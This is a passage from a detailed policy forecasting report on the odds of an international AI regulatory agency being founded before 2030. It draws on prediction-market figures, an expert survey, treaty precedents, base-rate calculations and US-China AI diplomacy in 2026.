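The June 2026 reading appears under the short title "US-China AI Treaty", which fits either question. It almost certainly belongs to the question about signing, because its single comment and 31 forecasters continue that series, while the other question already had three comments the year before. Forecasters therefore cut their estimate of the chance of a signed treaty before 2030 by two thirds in about seventeen months. This is a steeper fall than the decline from 20 to 16 to 12 percent that appears when readings from the two questions are combined.

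The forecasters lowered their estimates for later dates by much less. In both January 2025 and June 2026, they gave a 24% chance that a treaty would be signed between 2030 and 2034. Most of the recent change is therefore a loss of confidence in the next few years, and they still think a treaty in the 2030s is quite possible. Only a few dozen people took part, so the exact size of the shift doesn't mean much, but its direction is the same on both questions.

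Larger crowds gave low estimates too. In June 2026, 110 forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. A group of 144, which may overlap with the first, gave a 9 percent chance of any agreement between the two countries to limit frontier AI development before 2029, according to the questions listed beside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* An agreement can be much less formal than a treaty, which may explain why the second estimate is higher despite the earlier deadline.

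### What the agency and treaty forecasts imply together

The June figures give the agency 47 percent and a signed US-China treaty 12 percent, both before 2030. Each future with an agency in it either contains such a treaty or doesn't. The futures that contain both can add up to 12 points at most, because the treaty as a whole has only 12. With A for the agency and T for the treaty:

P(A and not T) = P(A) − P(A and T) ≥ P(A) − P(T) = 0.47 − 0.12 = 0.35

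So at least 35 of the 47 points, about three quarters, are in futures where the United States and China have signed no treaty to control or monitor AI development. The figure is 35 if every such treaty comes with an agency, and 41 if only half do.

If treaty diplomacy between the two leading AI powers failed completely, the forecast for an agency would fall from 47 percent to no less than about 40 percent. The probability of no treaty is 88 percent, and at least 35 points of that come from futures with an agency, so the chance of an agency given no treaty is at least 35/88.

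That only makes sense if most forecasters imagine an agency much weaker than the one OpenAI's founders described in 2023. An agency that limits how companies deploy their most powerful systems needs the consent of the countries where those companies are based, and binding consent to inspections normally takes a treaty. Without one, the options are a group of states that the United States, China or both decline to join, a UN organ with little power to compel anyone, or a technical body with light rules. Any of these might count as "regulatory" on a generous reading, but none would have much authority over data centres in the United States or China.

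The comparison is only approximate. Most of the 87 people who forecast the agency were not among the 31 who forecast the treaty, and medians don't follow the same rules as one person's probabilities. For example, if three people gave the agency and the treaty probabilities of 20% and 5%, 47% and 40%, and 65% and 12%, the medians would be 47% and 12%, as in June. Those medians differ by 35 points, but the individual gaps are 15, 7 and 53 points, so the median gap is 15.

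The treaty question is also narrower than "cooperation between the United States and China", and it could resolve no even if a full agency existed. The two countries could both join an agency that the UN General Assembly set up by resolution, without signing a treaty. They could also sign a treaty that founded an agency to oversee how companies *use* AI, which might not count as controlling or monitoring its development.

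This minimum changes with the estimates used. It falls to 30 points with the other June estimate for the agency, 42 percent, and to 21 with the agency at 47 percent and the treaty at its autumn 2025 level of 26 percent. Only a large change in the estimates would eliminate it. Unless those optimistic about the agency are also unusually optimistic about the treaty, a good part of the 47 percent covers bodies that don't bind both powers.

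### Manifold's higher prices

Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, have been more optimistic than forecasters on Metaculus. Manifold has its own copy of the IAEA question and several related markets. The November 2024 prices come from the list beside Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, the October 2025 prices from a later copy of that page, and the December 2025 prices from another list on Manifold.

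| Market | November 2024 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the IAEA question (before 2030) | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| IAEA-like watchdog in force by 30 May 2027 | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| Global organisation for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028 | not shown | 40% | 40% |
| At least 25 nations enforce common AI development standards by 2035 | 78% | not shown | 78% |
| Global AI watchdog in London by 1 January 2026 | not shown | 18% | 8% |

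These prices are inconsistent. A watchdog modelled on the IAEA and in force by May 2027 would almost certainly count as a global organisation for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028. Yet traders gave the watchdog a 64 percent chance and the global organisation, which had nineteen more months to appear, only 40 percent. The watchdog's price was also just two points below that of the copy of the IAEA question, which implied almost no chance that an agency would be founded in the 31 months between the two deadlines. It is hard to see why governments would found an agency either by the spring of 2027 or not at all this decade.

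In a busy market, people who noticed this would buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one until the gap closed, but hardly anyone was trading. Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* had 19 traders and 670 units of play money in June 2025, according to a copy of its page, and 20 traders and 690 units in December.

Traders have little reason to correct these prices. In November 2024 a "no" contract on the copy of the IAEA question cost 27 and paid 100, so a trader who believed the Metaculus figure of about 50 percent could expect to nearly double the stake. But the stake was play money, and the payment might not come until 2030. Long-running play-money markets can stay wrong for years without anyone losing much. The London market was similarly neglected at the low end of the probability scale. At most a month before the deadline, it still put the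 chance of a global watchdog at 8 percent, although nobody was setting one up.

More recent markets on stronger measures show lower probabilities. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23 percent, with nine traders. It requires a halt or ban above some threshold, with serious enforcement, before 2034. In the same month, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* showed a 6 percent chance that at least the United States and China would agree by the end of 2026 to restrict frontier research because of extinction risk.

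Manifold adds little to what Metaculus shows. The gap of around twenty points between the two sites on the same question seems to reflect a lack of trading on Manifold more than extra knowledge. The December prices are also a year old, and about two thirds of the time the watchdog market had left then has passed.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed mostly foreign policy professionals from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the results. Of the 362 responses, 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two, so the later questions on policy had about a third fewer answers.

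The main governance question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked about 2035. Respondents moved a slider between "fully fragmented", where each major country has its own competing framework, and "fully coherent" (100), where all major countries follow common rules "with enforcement mechanisms". The mean answer was 32 and the median was 29. More than 80 percent of respondents answered below 50, and 52 percent answered below 30.

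The slider didn't measure probability, so the median of 29 doesn't mean a 29 percent chance of coherent governance. A respondent who was certain that the world would end up with a few shared rules and a lot of rivalry would answer about 30, and so would someone who thought a strong global regime was possible but unlikely and averaged over the outcomes.

The respondents agreed much less about who would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. 46 percent expected the ability to stay concentrated among a few actors and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors, with few answers in between. An agency inspecting only two or three frontier developers would need the cooperation of only a couple of governments, but with dozens of developers it would need many more members and have many more sites to inspect.

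A later question in CFR's questionnaire was very close to the forecasting question. It asked how likely it was that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty would be in force that imposed binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI, with verification or enforcement comparable to the IAEA's. This wording avoids most of the problems with the Metaculus title because it specifies the legal stage and the powers. Brandt and Segal's write-up of the results doesn't give a figure for this question in the text.

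Asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035, respondents most often chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. They also expected the European Union to be an important driver. The other choices included the United States with its close partners, a process led by the UN, and a coalition of developing countries. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call a deal between Washington and Beijing a "dim prospect" given current relations.

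Respondents also said how each of several possible events in the next three years would change their estimates. More than 70 percent thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, which is almost true by definition. More than 70 percent also thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9 percent expected an accident to have minimal consequences. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance. For protests against AI, 44 percent expected more coherence and 35 percent expected a minimal effect.

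The shorter article overstates one of these results. It says more than 70 percent of respondents consider a serious accident the *most likely* trigger for change. But respondents rated the effect of each event separately, assuming it happened. They didn't rank the events or estimate how likely they were.

The sample limits how far these answers generalize. CFR recruited respondents by email from its individual and corporate members and through the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal don't present the group as representative of a wider population. Of those who answered the questions about themselves, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. The largest professional group, at 28 percent, worked in international relations or security, while 17 percent worked in AI or computer science. Seventy-three percent rated themselves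 at least familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent said the same of the technical side of AI.

Sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East each accounted for less than 1 percent of respondents, although most of WAICO's founding members are in these regions. The survey also closed exactly a month before those members began to sign. It is good evidence of what the American foreign policy establishment expects from the United States and its rivals, but a poor guide to what the governments of countries like Indonesia, Kenya or Brazil might do together.

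Other surveyed experts are no more optimistic about international institutions. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). They expected the multilateral system to decline over the following decade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A single government can do that under its own laws, so nearly the same odds for a new international regulator look high, unless a quite weak regulator would count.

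### Named experts for and against

Few specialists have made a dated prediction under their own names. Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, came closest on 5 October 2026, when he called an IAEA for AI unlikely in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), a Russian news report. He considers it practically impossible to verify that states are following the rules, because advanced projects may be secret, the technology has a huge number of users, and much of it has both civilian and military uses and spreads quickly into other systems. He also regards the Pentagon's position as a major factor. He gave no probability or date, and his argument applies much more to an agency that inspects than to one that writes standards.

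Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, argued for an international AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They published it on 6 July 2026, as governments met at the UN in Geneva, and saw the meetings as a chance to "begin building" one. They think AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect governments to do nothing before 2030, so it is weak evidence about the odds. It mainly shows that the idea still had serious advocates three years after OpenAI's post.

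### Why pessimism about governance can go with even odds for an agency

CFR's respondents expect a fragmented world in 2035, while Metaculus forecasters give nearly even odds that an agency will exist by 2030. Both can be right, because the coherent end of CFR's scale requires all major countries to follow common, enforced rules, while the title of Metaculus's IAEA question requires only one agency, with no minimum membership. If twenty countries founded a small AI inspectorate in 2029 and the United States and China ignored it, the IAEA question could resolve yes, but a CFR respondent might still give that world a coherence score of 25.

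Fragmentation may even make a new agency more likely, because rival blocs have a reason to build their own institutions first, whereas governments that expect to agree on one set of rules have a reason to wait. WAICO came about in a period of poor relations between the great powers. If a group of Western states responded with their own organisation, there would be two AI bodies and less coherent governance than before. Each new body would be another chance for one of the forecasting questions to resolve yes.

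The two sets of opinions are harder to reconcile on the question of powers. CFR's respondents most often named a US-China agreement as the route to a binding framework, but forecasters have put even a signed treaty between the two countries at 12 percent before 2030. Since the US-China route had only a plurality, most respondents may well have chosen other routes, such as the European Union, the UN or a coalition of smaller states, but none of these alone seemed as likely. Defending 47 percent for an agency with real regulatory powers requires believing that one of these other routes will work within about three years, without a deal between the two countries that matter most. The same number is much easier to defend for an agency with modest powers and a limited membership.

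## How long international organisations take to create

From early December 2026, governments have about 37 months to establish an AI agency before 2030. They have sometimes negotiated and signed a treaty to create a new organisation in less time. Bringing the treaty into force usually takes much longer. None of the three bodies below with inspection or monitoring powers went from first proposal to legal existence within 37 months.

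### Six precedents

| Body | Inspects or monitors | First serious proposal | Formal talks begin | Signature | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes | December 1953 | Soon afterwards | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| Chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | Yes | August 1968 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) | Yes | 1982 | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force |
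| International Criminal Court (ICC) | No | 1989 | 1994 | July 1998 | July 2002 |
| International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) | No | 1981 | April 2008 | January 2009 | July 2010 |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | No | No single date | No treaty talks | Founded by decision in 1988 | Not needed |

The IAEA is the best precedent for optimists. President Eisenhower proposed it on 8 December 1953, and twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, put forward a draft statute, according to the IAEA. *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, records that seventy states signed the statute on 26 October 1956. The agency dates its official birth to 29 July 1957, when Eisenhower ratified the statute, three years and eight months after his proposal.

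That figure depends on counting from 1953. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts from 1946 and gets more than ten years, because the first attempts at international control of nuclear energy failed between 1946 and 1948. OpenAI's 2023 proposal could turn out to be the AI equivalent of either 1946 or 1953. The early IAEA also did less inspecting than its reputation suggests. It was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new functions, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

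The chemical weapons treaty took twelve years to negotiate, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A chronology from the Federation of American Scientists helps explain why. In 1984 the United States presented a draft with systematic on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union immediately dismissed. The Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory inspections, with no right of refusal, only in August 1987. Governments then had to work out how to inspect a chemical plant without disrupting its business too much, so in 1989 the United States ran a trial inspection at a private American factory, and the Soviet Union and others ran their own. The final text was ready in 1992, but the treaty could not take effect until 180 days after the 65th state ratified it.

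Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty much faster, in under three years, but they required 44 named states to ratify it before it could enter into force. It still lacks ratification from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. The US Senate voted against it by 51 to 48 in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). The treaty was still not in force in September 2026, thirty years after the UN General Assembly adopted it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026).

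The other two treaties created the International Criminal Court and IRENA, neither of which carries out inspections. Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of an international criminal court in 1989, and negotiations ran from 1994 to July 1998, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The court came into legal existence in July 2002 and opened in March 2003, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States had voted against its statute. A UN conference heard the proposal for IRENA in 1981, but nothing came of it for 27 years. Governments met in Berlin in April 2008 to prepare the agency, and its statute came into force only 27 months later, according to IRENA.

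### Where the time goes

How long a treaty takes to enter into force after signature depends heavily on how many ratifications it needs and which states must ratify it. IRENA needed 25 ratifications and took 17 months. The International Criminal Court needed 60 and took almost four years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and took over four. The IAEA's statute was faster than any of these, with 26 ratifications in nine months, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017).

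WAICO's agreement has an even lower threshold. It enters into force after three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026), so two more after China's would be enough.

An AI inspectorate probably couldn't use such a low threshold. Any 25 governments can run an agency that gives advice on solar power, but an inspectorate is of little use unless it covers the states that have something to inspect. Its treaty could require ratification by a list of named states, as the test-ban treaty does, but then any state on the list could stop it from entering into force.

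It is less clear whether inspections also slow drafting. The IAEA and test-ban texts each took about three years, less than the criminal court's. The chemical weapons talks took thirteen years, in large part because of the Cold War. Five treaties are too few to make the averages very reliable.

An international body created by resolution needs no ratification. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change this way in 1988, but one critic cited in *International AI Institutions* notes that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came first.

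The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence is non-binding and also needed no long ratification process, but it still took about three years to create. Canada and France proposed it in 2017 and launched it in June 2020, according to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*. Before the launch, the Trump administration had to get a clause that kept the partnership from developing "high-level AI norms or policy".

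States can also combine the two methods by signing a treaty and then passing a resolution that sets up a temporary organisation while they wait for ratifications. The chemical weapons negotiators did this in 1993, and their preparatory commission first met less than four weeks after the signing, according to Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. IRENA's preparatory commission began work the day after states signed its treaty.

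The commission preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty was supposed to be temporary too. Signatory states created it on 19 November 1996, and its secretariat opened in Vienna four months later. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* describes an organisation that has its own legal standing and budget and whose tasks include building 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. It spends about 80 percent of its budget on verification. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. On-site inspections cannot begin until it is, but in most other respects the organisation already exists.

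If governments signed an AI treaty in 2029, they could set up a similar commission within weeks. That would strengthen the case for counting the agency as established even if the treaty was not yet in force.

### How often governments found organisations

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) counted 561 formal international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Only 24 of these date from before 1900, so governments founded an average of about five a year from 1900 to 2005. By 2015, 218 of the 561 had ceased to exist.

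New international organisations have been founded less often since the 1990s. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) found in *Cooperation under Autonomy* that the number of formal organisations rose sharply after the Second World War and levelled off in the 1990s. The total could stay flat while many new bodies replaced old ones, but counts of foundings also point to a decline. The Union of International Associations' *Foundation places of international organizations by cluster of types* (2024) lists 23 intergovernmental foundings for Belgium in the 1990s, 13 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. Over the same decades, Austria had 15, 4 and 3, and Canada had 12, 3 and 4. These counts include subsidiary and defunct bodies, and the recent ones are provisional, so the real decline may be smaller. Another standard source, the Correlates of War Project's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, stops in 2014.

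Governments have turned to cooperating through informal groupings, which hold regular high-level meetings but have no treaty and no secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal list 149 of them and find that their number has grown quickly since the 1980s. About 32 percent of these groupings deal with security, compared with 4 percent of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal think governments prefer informal groupings for security because governments keep more freedom of action and can hold discussions in secret. Both reasons also apply to advanced AI, but an informal grouping on AI would have no staff of its own, so it wouldn't be an international AI agency. *The new terrain of global governance* uses a looser definition, counting any organisation with a non-binding founding document as informal, and finds that such bodies make up a third of all operating organisations.

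The numbers leave out some bodies that could matter for AI. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excludes organisations created by other organisations, so her total would omit an AI office set up by the UN. An earlier study she cites found that such organisations were the majority. She also requires at least three member states, which would rule out a joint US-Chinese inspectorate.

She concludes that states often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one, which is a reason to expect a new AI agency. *International AI Institutions*, however, describes states as increasingly adapting existing organisations. All the organisations she studied were founded by 2005, so both could be right about their own period.

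### Choosing the reference class

A base rate requires a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. An AI agency fits several reference classes, and their base rates differ widely.

If the reference class is all formal organisations, and governments found them at half the twentieth-century pace, about eight would appear in the next 37 months. If one in twenty concerned AI, the expected number of AI organisations would be 0.4, which corresponds to a chance of about a third that at least one appears. If only one in ten of those could regulate, the chance of a regulator would fall to about 4 percent. Both fractions are guesses, and the estimates depend almost entirely on them, so this class is useful for little beyond showing that new organisations are not unusual.

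A narrower class is worldwide inspectorates for dangerous technologies. The treaties creating two such bodies in the table, the IAEA and the OPCW, have entered into force in the 81 years since 1945. That is a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, or roughly 7 percent over 37 months, for an inspectorate covering any dangerous technology. This class is much more similar to an AI agency, but a rate based on two events could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

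The five treaty bodies in the table can also serve as the reference class, with the time each spent waiting for its treaty to enter into force as the data. This has the advantage of including the one treaty that failed to enter into force. But all five treaties reached signature, so the class omits the many proposals that never did, such as the nuclear plans of 1946. Its rates are therefore probably too high for an agency that is still only a proposal.

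### From a yearly rate to a probability

A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If the rate *h* stays the same, the chance of getting through one year without an agency is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *t* years is that number multiplied by itself *t* times. The probability that an agency appears within *t* years is therefore

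P = 1 − (1 − h)^t

With 37 months left, *t* is 37/12, or about 3.08.

We can estimate *h* from the five treaty bodies by dividing the number of successes by the total years of waiting. The time from first proposal to entry into force adds up to about 119 years, counting the test-ban treaty up to today. Four of the five treaties have entered into force, which gives 4/119, or about 3 percent a year. Counting from the start of formal talks instead cuts the total to 64 years and raises the rate to about 6 percent. If signature counts as success, there are five successes in about 24 years of talks, or 21 percent a year.

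| Yearly rate | Chance by the end of 2029 | Chance by the end of 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 12% | First proposal to entry into force |
| 6% | 17% | 22% | Start of talks to entry into force |
| 10% | 28% | 35% | A guess that allows for AI's prominence |
| 21% | 52% | 62% | Start of talks to signature |

The same five treaties can support an estimate of 17 percent if "established" means in force, or 52 percent if it means signed. The choice of definition changes the estimate more than any plausible disagreement about the extra year to the end of 2030.

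Under the same formula, the June 2026 community prediction of 47 percent implies a yearly rate of almost 19 percent if spread evenly over the 37 months that now remain. That is close to the signature rate, which only applies once formal talks are under way. Forecasters who mean an agency with a treaty in force need a reason to think that the yearly rate for AI will be about three times the rate in the 6 percent row, or six times the rate in the 3 percent row.

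A constant rate also overestimates the chances of bodies that take a long time to set up. The formula gives an inspectorate the same chance of appearing next month as in December 2029, but an inspectorate that needs a treaty nobody has started to negotiate has almost no chance of appearing that soon. Nearly all of its probability falls late in the period, and much of it after the deadline.

### Laplace's rule of succession

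Another approach does without precedents. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from how long it has failed to happen. It treats every yearly rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely at the outset. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of *n* years without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m such years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a run of *n* quiet years continues for *m* more. The chance that it ends is what remains:

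P = m / (n + m + 1)

About three and a half years have passed since OpenAI's founders proposed an agency, and 3.08 years remain, so the rule gives 3.08/7.58, or 41 percent. Counting in months instead of years gives 37/80, or 46 percent. This nearly matches the Metaculus forecast but does little to confirm it, since the rule doesn't use any information about treaties.

The rule's answer is also very sensitive to the starting date. It falls to 23 percent if we start in 2017, when Canada and France proposed their partnership, and to 4 percent if we start in 1956, when AI research got its name. Later starts give high numbers mainly because the rule initially assigns the same probability to a yearly rate of 80 percent as to one of 3 percent, and three and a half years of data isn't enough to correct that. Few people who have followed a treaty negotiation would consider those rates equally likely.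 The rule is best kept for cases without usable precedents, and this case has them.

### Whether AI will speed governments up

AI develops much faster than nuclear power or chemistry did, so the world may need an agency sooner than these figures suggest one will be created. Backovsky and Bryson, who favour borrowing from nuclear governance, accept that the IAEA came only eleven years after Hiroshima and write that "we cannot wait 12 years to establish an AI control regime". They may well be right about the need, but it is weak evidence of what governments will do, because needing an agency doesn't make them agree on one.

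A better version of the objection concerns the years before talks begin. IRENA was an idea for 27 years before negotiations, which took only 27 months, so most of the delay came from a lack of interest. Governments do not lack interest in AI. If the stage before talks is already over, or if an AI disaster ended it, the forecast should use the shorter times measured from the start of talks instead of the longer times measured from the first proposal. In the table of rates, this raises the chance from 9 to 17 percent.

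The rest of the process is harder to speed up, because parliaments determine how long ratification takes. The US government sent the chemical weapons treaty to the Senate in November 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, four days before it entered into force. That took 41 months, longer than the time now left before 2030, even though a Republican president had supported the treaty and a Democratic one had submitted it. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators, so a minority can block it.

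Recent AI diplomacy hasn't been noticeably quicker either. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took roughly two years to negotiate before it opened for signature in September 2024, according to GPPi, a think tank in Berlin. It legally binds states that ratify it, but is far less intrusive than sending inspectors into data centres.

Fast-moving technology may even slow the drafting. Chemical weapons negotiators could spend years working out how to inspect a factory because factories stayed much the same, but AI negotiators would have to write rules that still made sense by the time parliaments approved them. The model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deals with this by letting the agency's head change some computing limits immediately, for up to thirty days, before an executive council has to agree. That keeps the rules current but requires governments to give up more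 control in advance, which is unlikely to win over a reluctant senate.

Parliaments sometimes act quickly. Eisenhower's government ratified the IAEA's statute nine months after signing it, and China approved WAICO's agreement in about four months. In both cases, a powerful government was ratifying an organisation it had proposed. The objection from speed is therefore fairly strong for a body that a great power backs and that needs few ratifications, but weak for an inspectorate that needs the consent of governments that didn't ask for it.

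### The latest date to begin

Counting back from 31 December 2029 at the pace of the quickest relevant precedent gives the latest date on which formal work could start. For a body founded by resolution, the table includes one year of talks. That figure is an estimate, and it would be too short if governments argued as long as they did over the Global Partnership.

| Kind of body | Pace assumed | Latest start |
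|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate with its treaty in force | IAEA, 3 years 8 months | May 2026 |
| Inspectorate with a signed treaty and a preparatory commission | CTBTO, 34 months | Late February 2027 |
| Body without inspectors, treaty in force | IRENA, 27 months | Early October 2027 |
| Body without inspectors, treaty signed | IRENA, just over 9 months | Mid-March 2029 |
| Body founded by resolution | About a year | End of 2028 |

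Governments could still create a full inspectorate before 2030, but they would now have to do it faster than they created the IAEA, and without the advantage of two rival superpowers working on the same draft. A waiting period like the 180 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention would make this harder, because the last necessary ratification would have to arrive by early July 2029.

An inspectorate could just about reach the stage of a signed treaty and a preparatory commission in time if serious talks begin this winter. Bodies without inspectors have more time, but IRENA's timetable is an optimistic guide because its supporters had been discussing the agency for decades before the talks opened. If the deadline is instead the end of 2030, every date moves a year later. At the IAEA's pace, a government would then have until May 2027 to propose an inspectorate and still have it working by the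 deadline.

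## The United States, China and the problem of verification

Talks on an inspectorate would have to open this winter to produce even a signed treaty before 2030. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier AI companies, started regular talks on AI in September 2026, but their announcements so far cover warnings, testing methods and military uses, not an agency or inspectors.

### Whether an agency needs both powers

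Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the clearest reason for treating the two countries as decisive. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect almost every other state to join a coalition led by both powers. The experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations also most often named a US-China deal as the route to binding rules.

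The forecast is only about whether an agency will exist, so this argument about whether it would work does not rule one out. The International Criminal Court opened although the United States had voted against its statute. Even the IAEA operated without the People's Republic of China until 1984, twenty years after China tested its first nuclear bomb.

Whether a new agency needs the United States and China depends on its powers. An inspectorate for the largest AI projects needs both, because it can't enter a laboratory without the host government's consent. A body that writes standards or trains officials needs only one of them, and WAICO has China's backing. Other states could also found a regulator without either country. It could set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, but it would learn only what companies chose to disclose about American and Chinese training runs.

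### What the US government will and won't accept

The Trump administration rejects international oversight of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump dislikes strong regulation of any kind. On the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said "Frankly, I won't allow that" about rules meant to control and suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

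The administration does supervise AI companies itself, though. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The legal publication Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. In September, Trump also reached an agreement with company executives. These arrangements between the White House and American firms give other governments no role, and the next president could probably drop them.

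Washington therefore objects mainly to supervision by foreigners. It might accept an agency that compared the results of each country's own tests, but it would almost certainly refuse one that sent inspectors to American data centres, at least under this president.

Chip export controls are the other main part of US policy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Export controls cost Nvidia and other American chipmakers sales, but they slow China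 down without restricting what American laboratories can develop. As long as the controls seem to work, Washington has little reason to limit its own AI development in exchange for Chinese limits.

A decent argument for this position is that the country in the lead gives up more under any common limit. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor an agreement, list the loss of the US lead and the leaking of sensitive information to inspectors among the drawbacks of their own plan.

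Pressure for regulation grew in 2026. In September, the heads of AI laboratories called for frontier development to slow down. Their call weakens the usual claim that it is outsiders who want to impose safety rules on the industry. It also gives companies a reason to support international rules, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, some of them Chinese. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) described weeks of growing calls for regulation from people in both technology and politics before the September summit.

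Trump was publicly unmoved, saying he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). A hawkish argument for talking to Beijing may persuade this administration more than the laboratory heads' warnings do. Former US officials made such an argument in July, saying that talks let Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

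### Why China builds its own institutions

China's government favours international governance of AI, with the UN at its centre. During his visit to the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", in the words of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China had already objected to exclusive groups and to barriers in the AI supply chain, the latter plainly a reference to American export controls.

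China has good reasons to look beyond Western groupings. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so it would join their work on AI as a guest. In an organisation full of developing countries, it has friendly governments, customers for its models and probably a majority against chip restrictions. WAICO also fits well with the strategy described in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), in which China courts other countries with open-source AI that they can download and run themselves.

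China's interest could be sincere even though, as American sceptics point out, the country in second place gains from anything that slows the leader. A government can want to catch up and also want to avoid a disaster. The better test is whether China would admit inspectors. It has admitted them to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its chemical industry wasn't in a race with America's, and WAICO, the AI body that China designed, has no inspectors.

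### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Trump and Xi in South Korea | A trade deal covering rare earths and US chip companies |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump in Beijing | Agreement to start new talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | Eighth round of trade consultations, in the US | First AI dialogue |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi in Washington | A continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
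| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined; humans involved in major military decisions |
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year, planned |

The 2025 deal between the United States and China was about commerce. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) led with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, critical minerals and retaliation against American semiconductor firms. AI was still a side issue when Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following May. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the technology issues.

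The first US-China dialogue on AI took place as part of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, the two governments made the dialogue ongoing and promised another round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents.

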